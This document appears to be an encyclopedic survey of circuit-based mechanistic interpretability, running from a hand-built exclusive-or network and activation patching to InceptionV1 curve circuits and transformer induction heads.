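# Circuit-based mechanistic interpretability of neural networks

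## What a circuit is and what it is meant to explain

Circuit-based mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Researchers break the network's computation into a graph of simple steps, each working on a quantity that a person can name, and then intervene on the network to check whether the graph is right. Such explanations are needed because developers design the training process, but training sets the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. In almost all cases, developers do not understand the resulting mechanisms (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). The programme took its present form in March 2020, when Olah and colleagues argued in *Zoom In* that a network's weights contain "meaningful algorithms", which researchers can recover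 by tracing how its neurons connect.

### A network small enough to explain completely

A neural network consists of many small computing units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. The most common nonlinear function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The layers between the network's input and output are called hidden layers. Weights and biases are fixed after training, while activations vary with the network's input.

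The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. It has a special place in the history of the subject because Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit of the early kind, which outputs 1 or 0 depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold, cannot compute it. Such a unit draws a straight line across the plane of possible inputs, and no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two hidden neurons are enough, though. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, give a set of weights that works, which amounts to this:

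- count = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- AND = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = count − 2 × AND

(The textbook's version puts the output through a ReLU as well, which makes no difference on the four inputs.)

| x1 | x2 | count neuron | AND neuron | output | output with the AND neuron set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

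The count neuron's activation is the number of ones in the input. The AND neuron's activation is 1 if both bits are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the count, minus two when both bits are on. Anyone who knows these three facts can predict the network's output for every input. They can also predict what will go wrong if the network is damaged, which they couldn't do from a table of inputs and outputs.

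"Number of ones" and "both bits on" are features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, either by a neuron or by a direction in the space of activations. No hidden neuron in the exclusive-or network represents exclusive-or, but a direction does. If we plot the two hidden activations as coordinates, the four inputs land on only three points, (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1), because the inputs (0,1) and (1,0) give identical activations. The output subtracts twice the second coordinate from the first, which corresponds to the direction (1, −2) and gives the correct values of 0, 1 and 0 at these points. Directions matter more in large networks, which may represent more features than they have neurons by letting them overlap, a hypothesis that researchers call superposition.

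In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features as the units of representation that cannot be broken into simpler independent factors, and they accept that some may match no human concept. This is probably safer than requiring every feature to have a name, since a network need not use quantities people have words for. The definition also leaves open whether a correct list of features would help anyone understand the network.

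A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that a researcher proposes as the explanation of some behaviour. Its nodes are features or components, and its edges are their influences on one another. In a small network that computes exclusive-or, the circuit is the entire network. In a large network, the circuit leaves out nearly everything, so a researcher who proposes one is also claiming that the rest of the network hardly matters for that behaviour.

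### Heat maps and probes

Older interpretability methods address different questions. The most familiar, input attribution, scores each part of the input for its influence on the output. The scores are usually calculated from gradients and displayed as a heat map. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) give the example of a film review, "The year's best and most unpredictable comedy", with a heat map highlighting the words that led a model to class it as positive. On the input (1,1), a heat map of the exclusive-or network correctly shades both bits equally, since changing either bit would change the answer. But a network that computed AND would produce the same heat map, which would not show that only the exclusive-or network counts and then corrects the count. Sharkey and colleagues describe the difference as one of scope, with attribution methods growing out of efforts to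 explain why a model made a particular decision and mechanistic work out of efforts to explain how it solves a whole class of problems.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but the network may not use it. This correlation is not enough to identify a circuit, which is a claim about what causes the network's outputs. Suppose someone gives the exclusive-or network a third hidden neuron that copies x1 and has an output weight of zero. A probe will recover x1 from the enlarged hidden layer without error, but the new neuron doesn't belong in the circuit because it has no effect on any answer.

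### Ablation

Causal claims require experiments, and nearly all experiments in this field consist of changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. The simplest is ablation, which removes a part's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, an average, or its value on another input.

The last column of the table shows the network's outputs after zero ablation of the AND neuron. Three are still correct, but the output for (1,1) is 2 instead of 0, because the count neuron still reaches 2 and the AND neuron no longer cancels it. This is exactly the failure that the circuit predicts. Zeroing the count neuron instead gives 0, 0, 0 and −2, so only the output for (0,0) is still correct.

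Overwriting the AND neuron with its average gives a different result. Its mean activation over the four inputs is one quarter, so under mean ablation the network subtracts a half from every count and outputs −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which are all wrong. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero because, they argue, zero has no special meaning for an activation. In this network zero does have a meaning ("not both"), and the neuron never takes the value one quarter. In a large network, researchers rarely know whether zero has such a meaning. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, suggests zero ablation when no contrasting pair of inputs is available, but warns that it pushes the network into states that ordinary inputs would not produce.

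### Activation patching

When a contrasting pair of inputs exists, activation patching allows a more precise experiment. It replaces one or more activations with their values from the other input and measures how the output changes. This takes three runs. The first uses the clean input, here (1,1), which gives 2 for the count neuron, 1 for the AND neuron and 0 for the output. The second uses the corrupted input, (1,0), which gives 1, 0 and 1 respectively. The third, the patched run, uses one of these inputs but takes the chosen activations from the run on the other.

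Researchers call it noising when they patch corrupted activations into the clean run. Patching in the AND neuron's corrupted value changes the output on (1,1) from 0 to 2 − 0 = 2, and patching in the count neuron's corrupted value changes it to 1 − 2 = −1. Both outputs are wrong, so each neuron is necessary. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether a part is sufficient to restore the clean answer. Patching in only the clean AND value gives 1 − 2 = −1, and patching in only the clean count gives 2 − 0 = 2. Patching in both gives the correct answer, 2 − 2 = 0, so the two neurons are sufficient together but not individually.

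Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric, and that researchers underrate this. When a result depends on two parts both being right, as it does here, noising one part at a time reveals both, while denoising one at a time reveals neither. When either part is enough on its own, the reverse is true. The intact part still produces the result when the other is noised, so a researcher who relied on noising would conclude that neither mattered. Real language models contain backup parts of this kind.

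The choice of measurement can mislead as well. A common one is the share of the clean behaviour that a patch restores:

share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in a word, uses this formula. If we apply it to the denoising runs above, with the output itself as the measure, the AND neuron scores (−1 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 2, or 200 per cent, even though the patched output of −1 is as far from the correct 0 as the corrupted output of 1 was. The count neuron scores −100 per cent. The formula is easy to interpret when the patched output falls between the clean and corrupted outputs, which is typical but not guaranteed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics and corruption methods on models of up to six billion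 parameters and found that the choice of either could change the interpretability results.

The result also depends on the choice of input pair. With (1,0) as the clean input and (0,0) as the corrupted one, the AND neuron is at 0 on both, so patching it changes nothing, and patching the count neuron alone restores the answer. Someone who tried only this pair would report a circuit of one neuron and miss half of the mechanism. Patching reveals only the parts that deal with the difference between the two inputs.

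Path patching, a finer variant, changes the input one part receives from another without changing what the other parts receive from that same source. Suppose that on the clean input (1,1), the AND neuron receives x1 = 0 while the count neuron still receives x1 = 1. The output is then 2. This establishes an edge of the graph from x1 to the AND neuron, whereas ordinary patching would establish only a node.

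### The same ideas in a language model

Most of the networks relevant here are transformers, the design behind large language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those so far. Jurafsky and Martin, in a 2025 chapter of their textbook, describe this process as a stream. The model looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and adds information about the token's position. The resulting vector is the start of the residual stream, a running sum at each token that every component reads from and adds to. In the original 2017 transformer, these vectors had 512 numbers. The components are arranged in a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer.

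An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. It assigns weights that sum to one to the current token and all earlier tokens, then computes a weighted sum of the information it extracts from each. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" means the chicken, but if "tired" were replaced with "wide", "it" would mean the road. A vector for the word "it" alone doesn't contain enough information to determine which is meant, so the model has to bring in information from elsewhere in the sentence, and only attention heads can do this. The MLP layer transforms each token's representation separately. Like the exclusive-or network, it has one hidden layer of neurons and then computes weighted sums of their activations, but it is far larger, with 2,048 neurons per layer in the original transformer.

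After the last block, an unembedding step turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Researchers often summarise a behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one.

In an example of patching from Heimersheim and Nanda, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted one is "The Louvre is in". A researcher saves the activations from the Colosseum run, then runs the Louvre prompt with one MLP layer's output replaced by the saved version, and checks whether the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" shifts towards Rome. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model handles the landmark's identity. Contrasting the prompt with its Italian translation would instead locate the parts that track the language,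 and contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" would locate the parts that select which fact to recall. Ablation cannot separate these functions, because deleting an activation removes all the information it carries.

Such sweeps suggest a circuit. To confirm it, the researcher noises everything outside the proposed circuit at once, over a wide range of prompts, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Researchers disagree about how to score persistence.

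### Three working assumptions

The programme rests on three assumptions. The first is that a network's features are meaningful, in that they correspond to properties a person can recognise. The second is that the network is modular, with separable parts that do different jobs, only some of which matter on any one input. The third is that the graph left after removing the irrelevant parts is small enough to read. Olah and colleagues added a bolder claim, universality, that similar features and circuits appear in different models.

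The exclusive-or network meets all three assumptions because somebody chose its weights by hand. A trained network may not meet them, and the studies discussed below, from the image classifiers of 2020 to the language models of 2026, test each assumption. Memorised facts may be the hardest case. Exclusive-or has useful intermediate steps because its four answers follow a rule, whereas a list of which athlete plays which sport follows hardly any. After trying to work out how a language model recalls such a list, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind asked what kinds of explanation are possible when a network has simply memorised the answers.

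## 2020-2021: Image classifiers and the first claims about circuits

InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google published in 2014, was the first trained network that researchers set out to explain neuron by neuron. A team at OpenAI led the effort. The network sorts photographs into a thousand categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to work through, according to Distill, the online journal that hosted the project. Olah said in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, that by the middle of that year the team understood about 3,000 of the neurons quite well and had covered about 80 per cent of the early layers.

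InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image and has a separate activation for each position. The connection from one neuron to another is therefore a small grid of weights, often five by five, with one weight for each relative position. A researcher who knows what both neurons respond to can view the grid as a picture.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims about such networks:

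1. Features are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions in the space of activations, often to single neurons, and people can understand them.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" called its claims speculative and deliberately stated them strongly. It cited the precedent of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839 and was badly wrong about the third.

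Even the first claim was controversial. Sceptics argued that image classifiers depend mostly on texture, or on patterns that people cannot see, and that a supposed dog detector might really be a fur detector. Olah and colleagues answered with examples from InceptionV1 at several levels of abstraction: neurons for curves, neurons for dog heads in any pose, and a family of neurons that nobody had thought to look for. Neurons in this last family respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, a pattern common at the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021) later described them at length. The curve neurons received by far the most thorough treatment.

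### Ten neurons that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in a layer called mixed3b and argued that each responds to curves in one range of orientations. They did most of their detailed work on one neuron, 3b:379, using several tests that could have given conflicting results.

"Curve Detectors" (2020) began with feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. For the neurons it studied, the result was always a curve, even with an added term that rewarded variety. This is causal evidence, since the procedure adds only what raises the activation. But it shows only what activates a neuron most strongly, so it could miss a second feature that activates the neuron more weakly.

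"Curve Detectors" then tested neuron 3b:379 on ordinary photographs. Many of those that activated it most strongly showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers split the neuron's input into contributions from the neurons in the previous layer, each contribution being an activation times a weight. This showed that the neuron was responding to the curves in the pictures. Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation.

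The match was poorer for weak activations, where the neuron often fired for images that Cammarata had labelled as having no curve. Some of these images did contain faint curves, which showed up in the attribution pictures. Cammarata had missed them after staring at so many curves that afterimages set in. The neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, usually weakly. When the team weighted each case by the size of the activation, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the total. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. That may be right, but it is the least secure part of the argument, and it concerns most of the cases in which the neuron fires.

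The team also rotated an image that activated one curve neuron. That neuron's activation fell and that of the next neuron in the family rose, as expected of rotated copies of one detector. They then drew artificial curves so they could vary one property at a time. Some drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and changing the colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles produced a weaker response, mostly when one side of the angle lay along the preferred curve, and rounding the corner strengthened it. This is good evidence that the neurons don't respond to just any shape at the right tilt.

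The same drawings showed that the detectors are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. They also showed that the ten neurons leave gaps in the range of orientations, which neurons that respond to two curves at once partly fill. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of learned features, and found further curve detectors in the gaps, spread over neurons that had seemed uninterpretable. The original ten were correctly identified, but a search that examined one neuron at a time had missed the others.

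### Reading a curve from the weights

All of this concerns what the neurons respond to. The second claim requires explaining how the network computes the response, which is simple for curves. The first layer detects edges, later layers combine short edges into lines and small curves, and mixed3b combines those into larger curves with a radius of about 60 pixels.

The last step, from early curve detectors to full ones, is the easiest to see. In the grid of weights between an early detector and a full one with the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve, with small or negative weights around them. At each point on the curve, an early detector that finds a matching piece of curve raises the full detector's activation. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. For full detectors with other orientations, the whole pattern of weights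 is rotated to match, so a researcher who understands one detector in the family understands most of the others.

Olah and colleagues reported many smaller weights whose role they didn't know. The grids they displayed also merge two steps of the computation into one and ignore a ReLU between them, so the grids only closely approximate the network's arithmetic.

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their description of the curve-detection algorithm by using it alone to rebuild the circuit by hand. A short Python program set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, about 50,000 parameters. On drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons had roughly the same activations as the trained ones. They did less well with colour and texture, which the description had mostly left out. The experiment shows that the described algorithm is enough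 to detect curves, but it can't show that the trained network does nothing else. Drawn curves are also the inputs on which a simplified copy is most likely to match the original.

### Dogs, cars and neurons with several meanings

Circuits in later layers detect objects. For dog heads, Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through the network, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and a later neuron responds to heads facing either way. A network could recognize dog heads from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, so they were surprised that training had produced a more orderly circuit. They had argued that circuits are falsifiable because anyone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing it. Olah described such an edit in the 2020 talk. After the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks,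 the network misclassified animals that faced right.

The car circuit is the one people usually remember. A neuron in the layer mixed4c responds to cars, and its strongest inputs come from neurons for windows, car bodies and wheels. The weights on these inputs depend on where each part appears. Windows raise the neuron's activation at the top of its field of view and lower it at the bottom. Wheels do the reverse, and the car body counts most in the lower part. A wheel above a window is evidence against a car. This circuit is about as close as a trained network comes to the exclusive-or example, because it has named quantities, a readable rule and an obvious prediction about which images would produce the wrong response.

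Olah and colleagues expected to find another car neuron in the next layer, but the car neuron's strongest connections led to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. They concluded that the network had formed a clean car feature and then spread it across neurons that also detected other things. Since cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, the two could still be distinguished in a later layer, and the network would need one fewer neuron. They called this superposition. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Olah, now thinks they misread it (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026).

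Some neurons had several apparently unrelated meanings. The standard example, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation produced whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets separately, which is evidence against the neuron detecting some subtle property that all three share. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and admitted that they were a major obstacle. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relationships, so researchers cannot interpret it as they would a weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron. The first claim allowed for polysemantic neurons in principle, because it defined features as directions, which often but not always correspond to individual neurons. But in 2020 the team had no general way to find the right directions.

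### Does the network come apart?

The curve circuit concerns ten neurons in a layer of 480. It is an explanation only if the other 470 mostly do something else. It therefore depends on the modularity assumption, and in practice on the parts of the network being connected weakly enough to study separately. Polysemantic neurons make this separation harder because each belongs to several parts at once.

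The most striking evidence in favour came from InceptionV1, whose layers split into parallel branches that cannot exchange information until they rejoin. Although training does not assign specialisms to branches, Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that in the layer mixed3a, all nine neurons that contrast black-and-white with colour were in a branch with 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If neurons fell into branches at random, the chance of this would be below (1/8)^9, or about one in 134 million. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons were in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons, and the corresponding chance is below (1/5)^30.

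The specialisation is clearly not due to chance, but convolution size might explain it better than branching does. In both layers, the specialised branch also has the largest convolutions, which suit some features better than others. Voss and colleagues replied that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, yet the branch with the largest convolutions specialises in colour in one layer and in curves in the other. Bozoukov (2025) found specialised branches in later layers too. Similar features there tended to appear in branches with the same convolution size, which suggests that size does play some part.

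Engineers had built the branches in, and most networks don't have them, so Voss and colleagues examined the first two layers of networks that don't branch there. They took the absolute values of the weights between the layers and used singular value decomposition to find the main patterns in how the neurons connect. The largest pattern separated colour from black-and-white, the same division that appears in networks with two branches. This suggests that branching exposes a division that would exist anyway, at least at the start of the network, where features are simplest. In the later layers of AlexNet, an older classifier with two branches, they could make out only dozens of small clusters and weren't confident that these were more than noise.

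A more general approach uses only the strength of the connections between neurons, not what the neurons respond to. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated each network as a graph, used the absolute values of the weights as edge strengths, and divided the graph into twelve clusters with an algorithm. For each cluster, they divided the total weight of the connections leaving it by the total weight attached to its neurons, then added up the twelve results. The sum would be 0 if no connections ran between clusters and about 11 if connections were spread evenly over the network. Their small untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4.

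Training usually lowered the score. But any uneven set of weights will cluster a little, so each trained network was compared with copies whose weights had been shuffled within each layer. Each of six large image classifiers was more clusterable than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies. Results for smaller networks were mixed and depended on the training method. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (Filan, Hod and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, gave weaker evidence of modularity than its title suggests. Of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies and five were less clusterable than all of theirs.

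In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) objected that a cluster of strong connections need not have its own function. They instead chose one part of a task, froze a trained network's weights and searched for the smallest set of weights that could still perform that part. In a network trained both to add and to multiply, the two operations shared fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output, so there was some specialisation. Image classifiers also had weights that mattered for a single category, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy on that category.

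When the researchers trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, the networks unexpectedly learned two adders, although one would have been enough. After the researchers removed every weight that a simple feedforward network needed for the first pair, its accuracy on the second was still 94 per cent. The two adders can be separated cleanly, as modularity requires, which helps anyone trying to explain the network. But understanding one doesn't explain the other, and a network that solves the same problem separately in many places could be modular and still far too large to understand.

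Trained networks are more modular than expected by chance, but much less modular than a diagram of boxes and arrows implies. These experiments measured connections or performance over whole tasks, so they did not directly test whether only some parts of a network matter for any given input.

### How far universality has held

Olah and colleagues described their own evidence for the third claim as anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four families of image classifier, and in models trained on photographs of places instead of objects. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* adds a hint from brains. It reports many artificial units whose preference for curved boundaries approaches that of neurons in V4, a middle stage of the primate visual system. These are all fairly simple visual features that any system learning from natural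 images might need, so they provide little evidence about more complex features such as cars, and none about language.

Circuits research could continue if this claim proved false, but it would take more work. If the same features recur across models, researchers can build a catalogue of them, which Olah and colleagues compared to the periodic table. Otherwise, they must investigate each important model separately and start again when a developer replaces it. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) warned that in that case the field might be wasting much of its effort on small models. They trained small networks from different random starting weights on problems such as combining two rearrangements of five objects. One family of algorithms described all the solutions, but the circuits varied from one training run to the next.

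Results for language models are similarly mixed. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study that compared GPT-2 models differing only in their random starting weights and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts across models. Features extracted with sparse autoencoders matched much better, even between different architectures, so part of the disagreement may come from comparing individual neurons.

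Reviewers now distinguish two versions of the claim. Weak universality means that models converge on similar algorithms or patterns of computation, while strong universality means that their internal representations converge as well. Bereska and Gavves found support only for the weak version. Two years later, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) largely agreed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, adding that the usual evidence for the strong version relies on similarity measures that recent studies have found to be fragile. If only the weak version holds, a researcher who has explained one model knows what to look for in the next, but still has to check whether it is there and, if so, where.

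## 2021-2022: Attention heads written as algebra, and the induction circuit

The methods that worked on InceptionV1 do not carry over directly to language models. An attention head takes information from different places in every text, so it has no fixed grid of weights to view as a picture. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) therefore started with transformers simple enough to study by multiplying matrices. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, they left out the MLP layers and ignored biases and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a component. Their models had at most two layers of attention heads, whereas GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, had 96 layers, with MLPs as well.

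### A sum of paths

A transformer with no layers computes its logits as W_U W_E t, where W_E is the embedding matrix, W_U is the unembedding matrix, and t is a vector with a 1 in the current token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. Its prediction depends only on the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

Now add one layer of attention heads. Let A^h_ij be the attention weight that head h at position i gives to position j, and W_OV^h the matrix by which it multiplies each source's vector before adding the weighted sum to the residual stream. Once the attention weights are known, every step is multiplication or addition, so we can expand the brackets as in school algebra:

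logits at i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The first path follows the residual stream directly, and each of the others passes through one head. Elhage and colleagues call this "path expansion". It is exact for the simplified model, unlike the description of the curve circuit, which ignored a ReLU.

The attention weights come from a separate calculation. The head computes a vector called a query from the current token and a vector called a key from each token it could attend to. The score for each pair is the dot product of query and key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights:

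A^h_ij = softmax over j of t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E) t_j

The two bracketed matrices describe everything the head does. The query-key circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, determines where the head attends. Its entry for each pair of tokens is the attention score when one is the current token and the other is a possible source. The output-value circuit, W_U W_OV^h W_E, gives the effect that each source token, once attended to, has on the logit of each possible next token. "Circuit" here means the matrix for a whole path through a head, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning in the field. The two circuits are separable. If a researcher saves the attention weights from one run and holds them fixed in a second, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

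### What one layer can do

A head in a one-layer model links three tokens: an earlier source token, the current token and a possible next token. Elhage and colleagues call these triples skip-trigrams and found them by searching the two matrices for large entries. One was "Israel … K" followed by "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament. Most heads did a crude kind of copying, attending to an earlier token that could plausibly come next and raising its logit.

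The matrices also predict mistakes. Suppose a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" to predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The output-value circuit depends only on the source, "keep", so it makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely whichever preposition came last. The head must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The researchers often found errors of this kind, which would baffle someone who saw only the model's outputs.

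Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the one-layer model to that of someone who knows how to query a large database. No algorithm remains hidden, but nobody could hold the contents in their head. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one output-value matrix has 2.5 billion entries. The model shows that a complete and exact account of a network can still violate the third working assumption, that the graph is small enough to read.

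### How heads combine

A second layer allows heads to compose, because its heads read a residual stream to which the first layer has already added information. That information can enter a later head's query, key or value (the vector that the head passes on from a source). Elhage and colleagues called these Q-, K- and V-composition. The first two change where the later head attends. V-composition chains two movements of information, so that the pair acts like one extra "virtual" head with its own attention pattern and output-value matrix. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, which would make a deep model hard to read path by path.

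V-composition mattered little in the two-layer model the researchers examined. When they held all attention weights fixed and removed the paths that ran through two heads in succession, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, changed only slightly. K-composition mattered far more. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads used its output in their keys. These second-layer heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the same token will follow it again.

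A one-layer model cannot, in general, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. Take the text "Mira Patel thanked Mira", with each word as one token and a marker at the start. To predict "Patel", a head at the second "Mira" should attend to "Patel", but in one layer the key at "Patel" contains nothing about the word before it. The model could predict "Patel" only if it had learned in training that "Patel" often follows "Mira".

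The previous-token head supplies the missing information. In the invented numbers below, it gives 0.9 of its attention to the previous token and 0.1 to the current one. It writes information about those tokens into a part of the residual stream that the current token's own embedding does not use. The induction head at the final "Mira" then compares its query, "Mira", with this added information at every position. Each position's score is five times the amount of "Mira" in its added information.

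| Token | Added by the previous-token head | Score | Attention from the final "Mira" |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 1.0 start marker | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mira | 0.9 start marker, 0.1 Mira | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Patel | 0.9 Mira, 0.1 Patel | 4.5 | 0.94 |
| thanked | 0.9 Patel, 0.1 thanked | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mira | 0.9 thanked, 0.1 Mira | 0.5 | 0.02 |

The induction head attends almost entirely to "Patel", the token that came after the first "Mira". Its output-value circuit copies the tokens it attends to. If it adds ten times the total attention on each token to that token's logit, "Patel" gains 9.4, "Mira" 0.3 and "thanked" 0.1. Zero ablation of the previous-token head leaves the induction head intact but gives it nothing to match, so all five scores become equal. Each position then receives 0.2 of the attention, and "Mira", which appears twice, gains 4 while "Patel" gains 2.

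The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs the model never saw together in training. Elhage and colleagues tested this with sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help, and the heads still attended to the right places. They also checked the weights for copying, which roughly means that attending to some mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture. When this happens, the output-value matrix has a positive eigenvalue. The matrix that compares the current token with each earlier token's predecessor should have positive eigenvalues too. Every induction head scored near the maximum on both tests. The researchers acknowledged that eigenvalues are an imperfect test, because a matrix can have only positive ones and still lower some tokens' own logits.

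Olah later reported that a software bug had introduced errors into the diagram of how the heads compose. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but it also shows that two of the induction heads use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head circuit is therefore the minimal version, and even this small model had learned a slightly more elaborate one.

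In 2021 the team could not extract features from superposition, so it described heads by their eigenvalues. Olah restated the mechanism more simply in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). A previous-token head turns a feature X into a feature prev(X), meaning "the last token was X". The query-key circuit of an induction head matches X with prev(X), and its output-value circuit turns the feature at the attended token into say(X), which makes the model output X.

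### An abrupt change in training

In the second paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text to improve its predictions without changing its weights. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. They also defined induction heads by behavior that can be tested without reading any weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

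"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" (2022) followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much lower each model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, this difference rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. A difference of 0.4 nats means that, on a geometric average, the model assigns the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it assigns the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same window, when the loss curve also had a visible bump. Predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* changed as an induction head would change them. The models became better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier instances of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

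To test whether induction heads cause in-context learning or only form at the same time, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. Their "smeared key" models mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it. In the example above, this would put "Mira" into the key at "Patel" without an earlier head. With smeared keys, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. The researchers also ablated individual heads in small models and found that, in those without MLPs, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads.

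The evidence for large models was indirect. The largest had 13 billion parameters, and the researchers had no ablations for full-scale models. They did find heads in it that met the strict definition on random tokens and also did more abstract work. One attended to the corresponding word in an English, French or German translation. Another handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", whose labels depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. These examples suggested that an induction head might match similar things as well as identical tokens. The remaining arguments were that the known mechanism could plausibly extend to such matches and that measurements looked alike across model sizes.

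Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as "strong, causal" for small attention-only models, "medium, causal" for small models with MLPs, and "medium, correlational" for large models. The evidence was weaker in models with MLPs partly because an MLP can process what a head has moved, so ablating the head also removes the MLP's contribution and makes the head's share hard to measure. The large models had only about 15 saved checkpoints each, which makes a coincidence in timing less surprising. The abrupt change during training might also mark the point at which a model first learns to use its layers together, with induction heads as just one of several results.

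After the abrupt change, the difference in loss was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one, a result that deserved more attention than it got. Large models gained most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens, before the measurement began. A two-layer model is unlikely to pick up a new task from examples as well as a large one, so the difference in loss was probably a poor measure of that ability.

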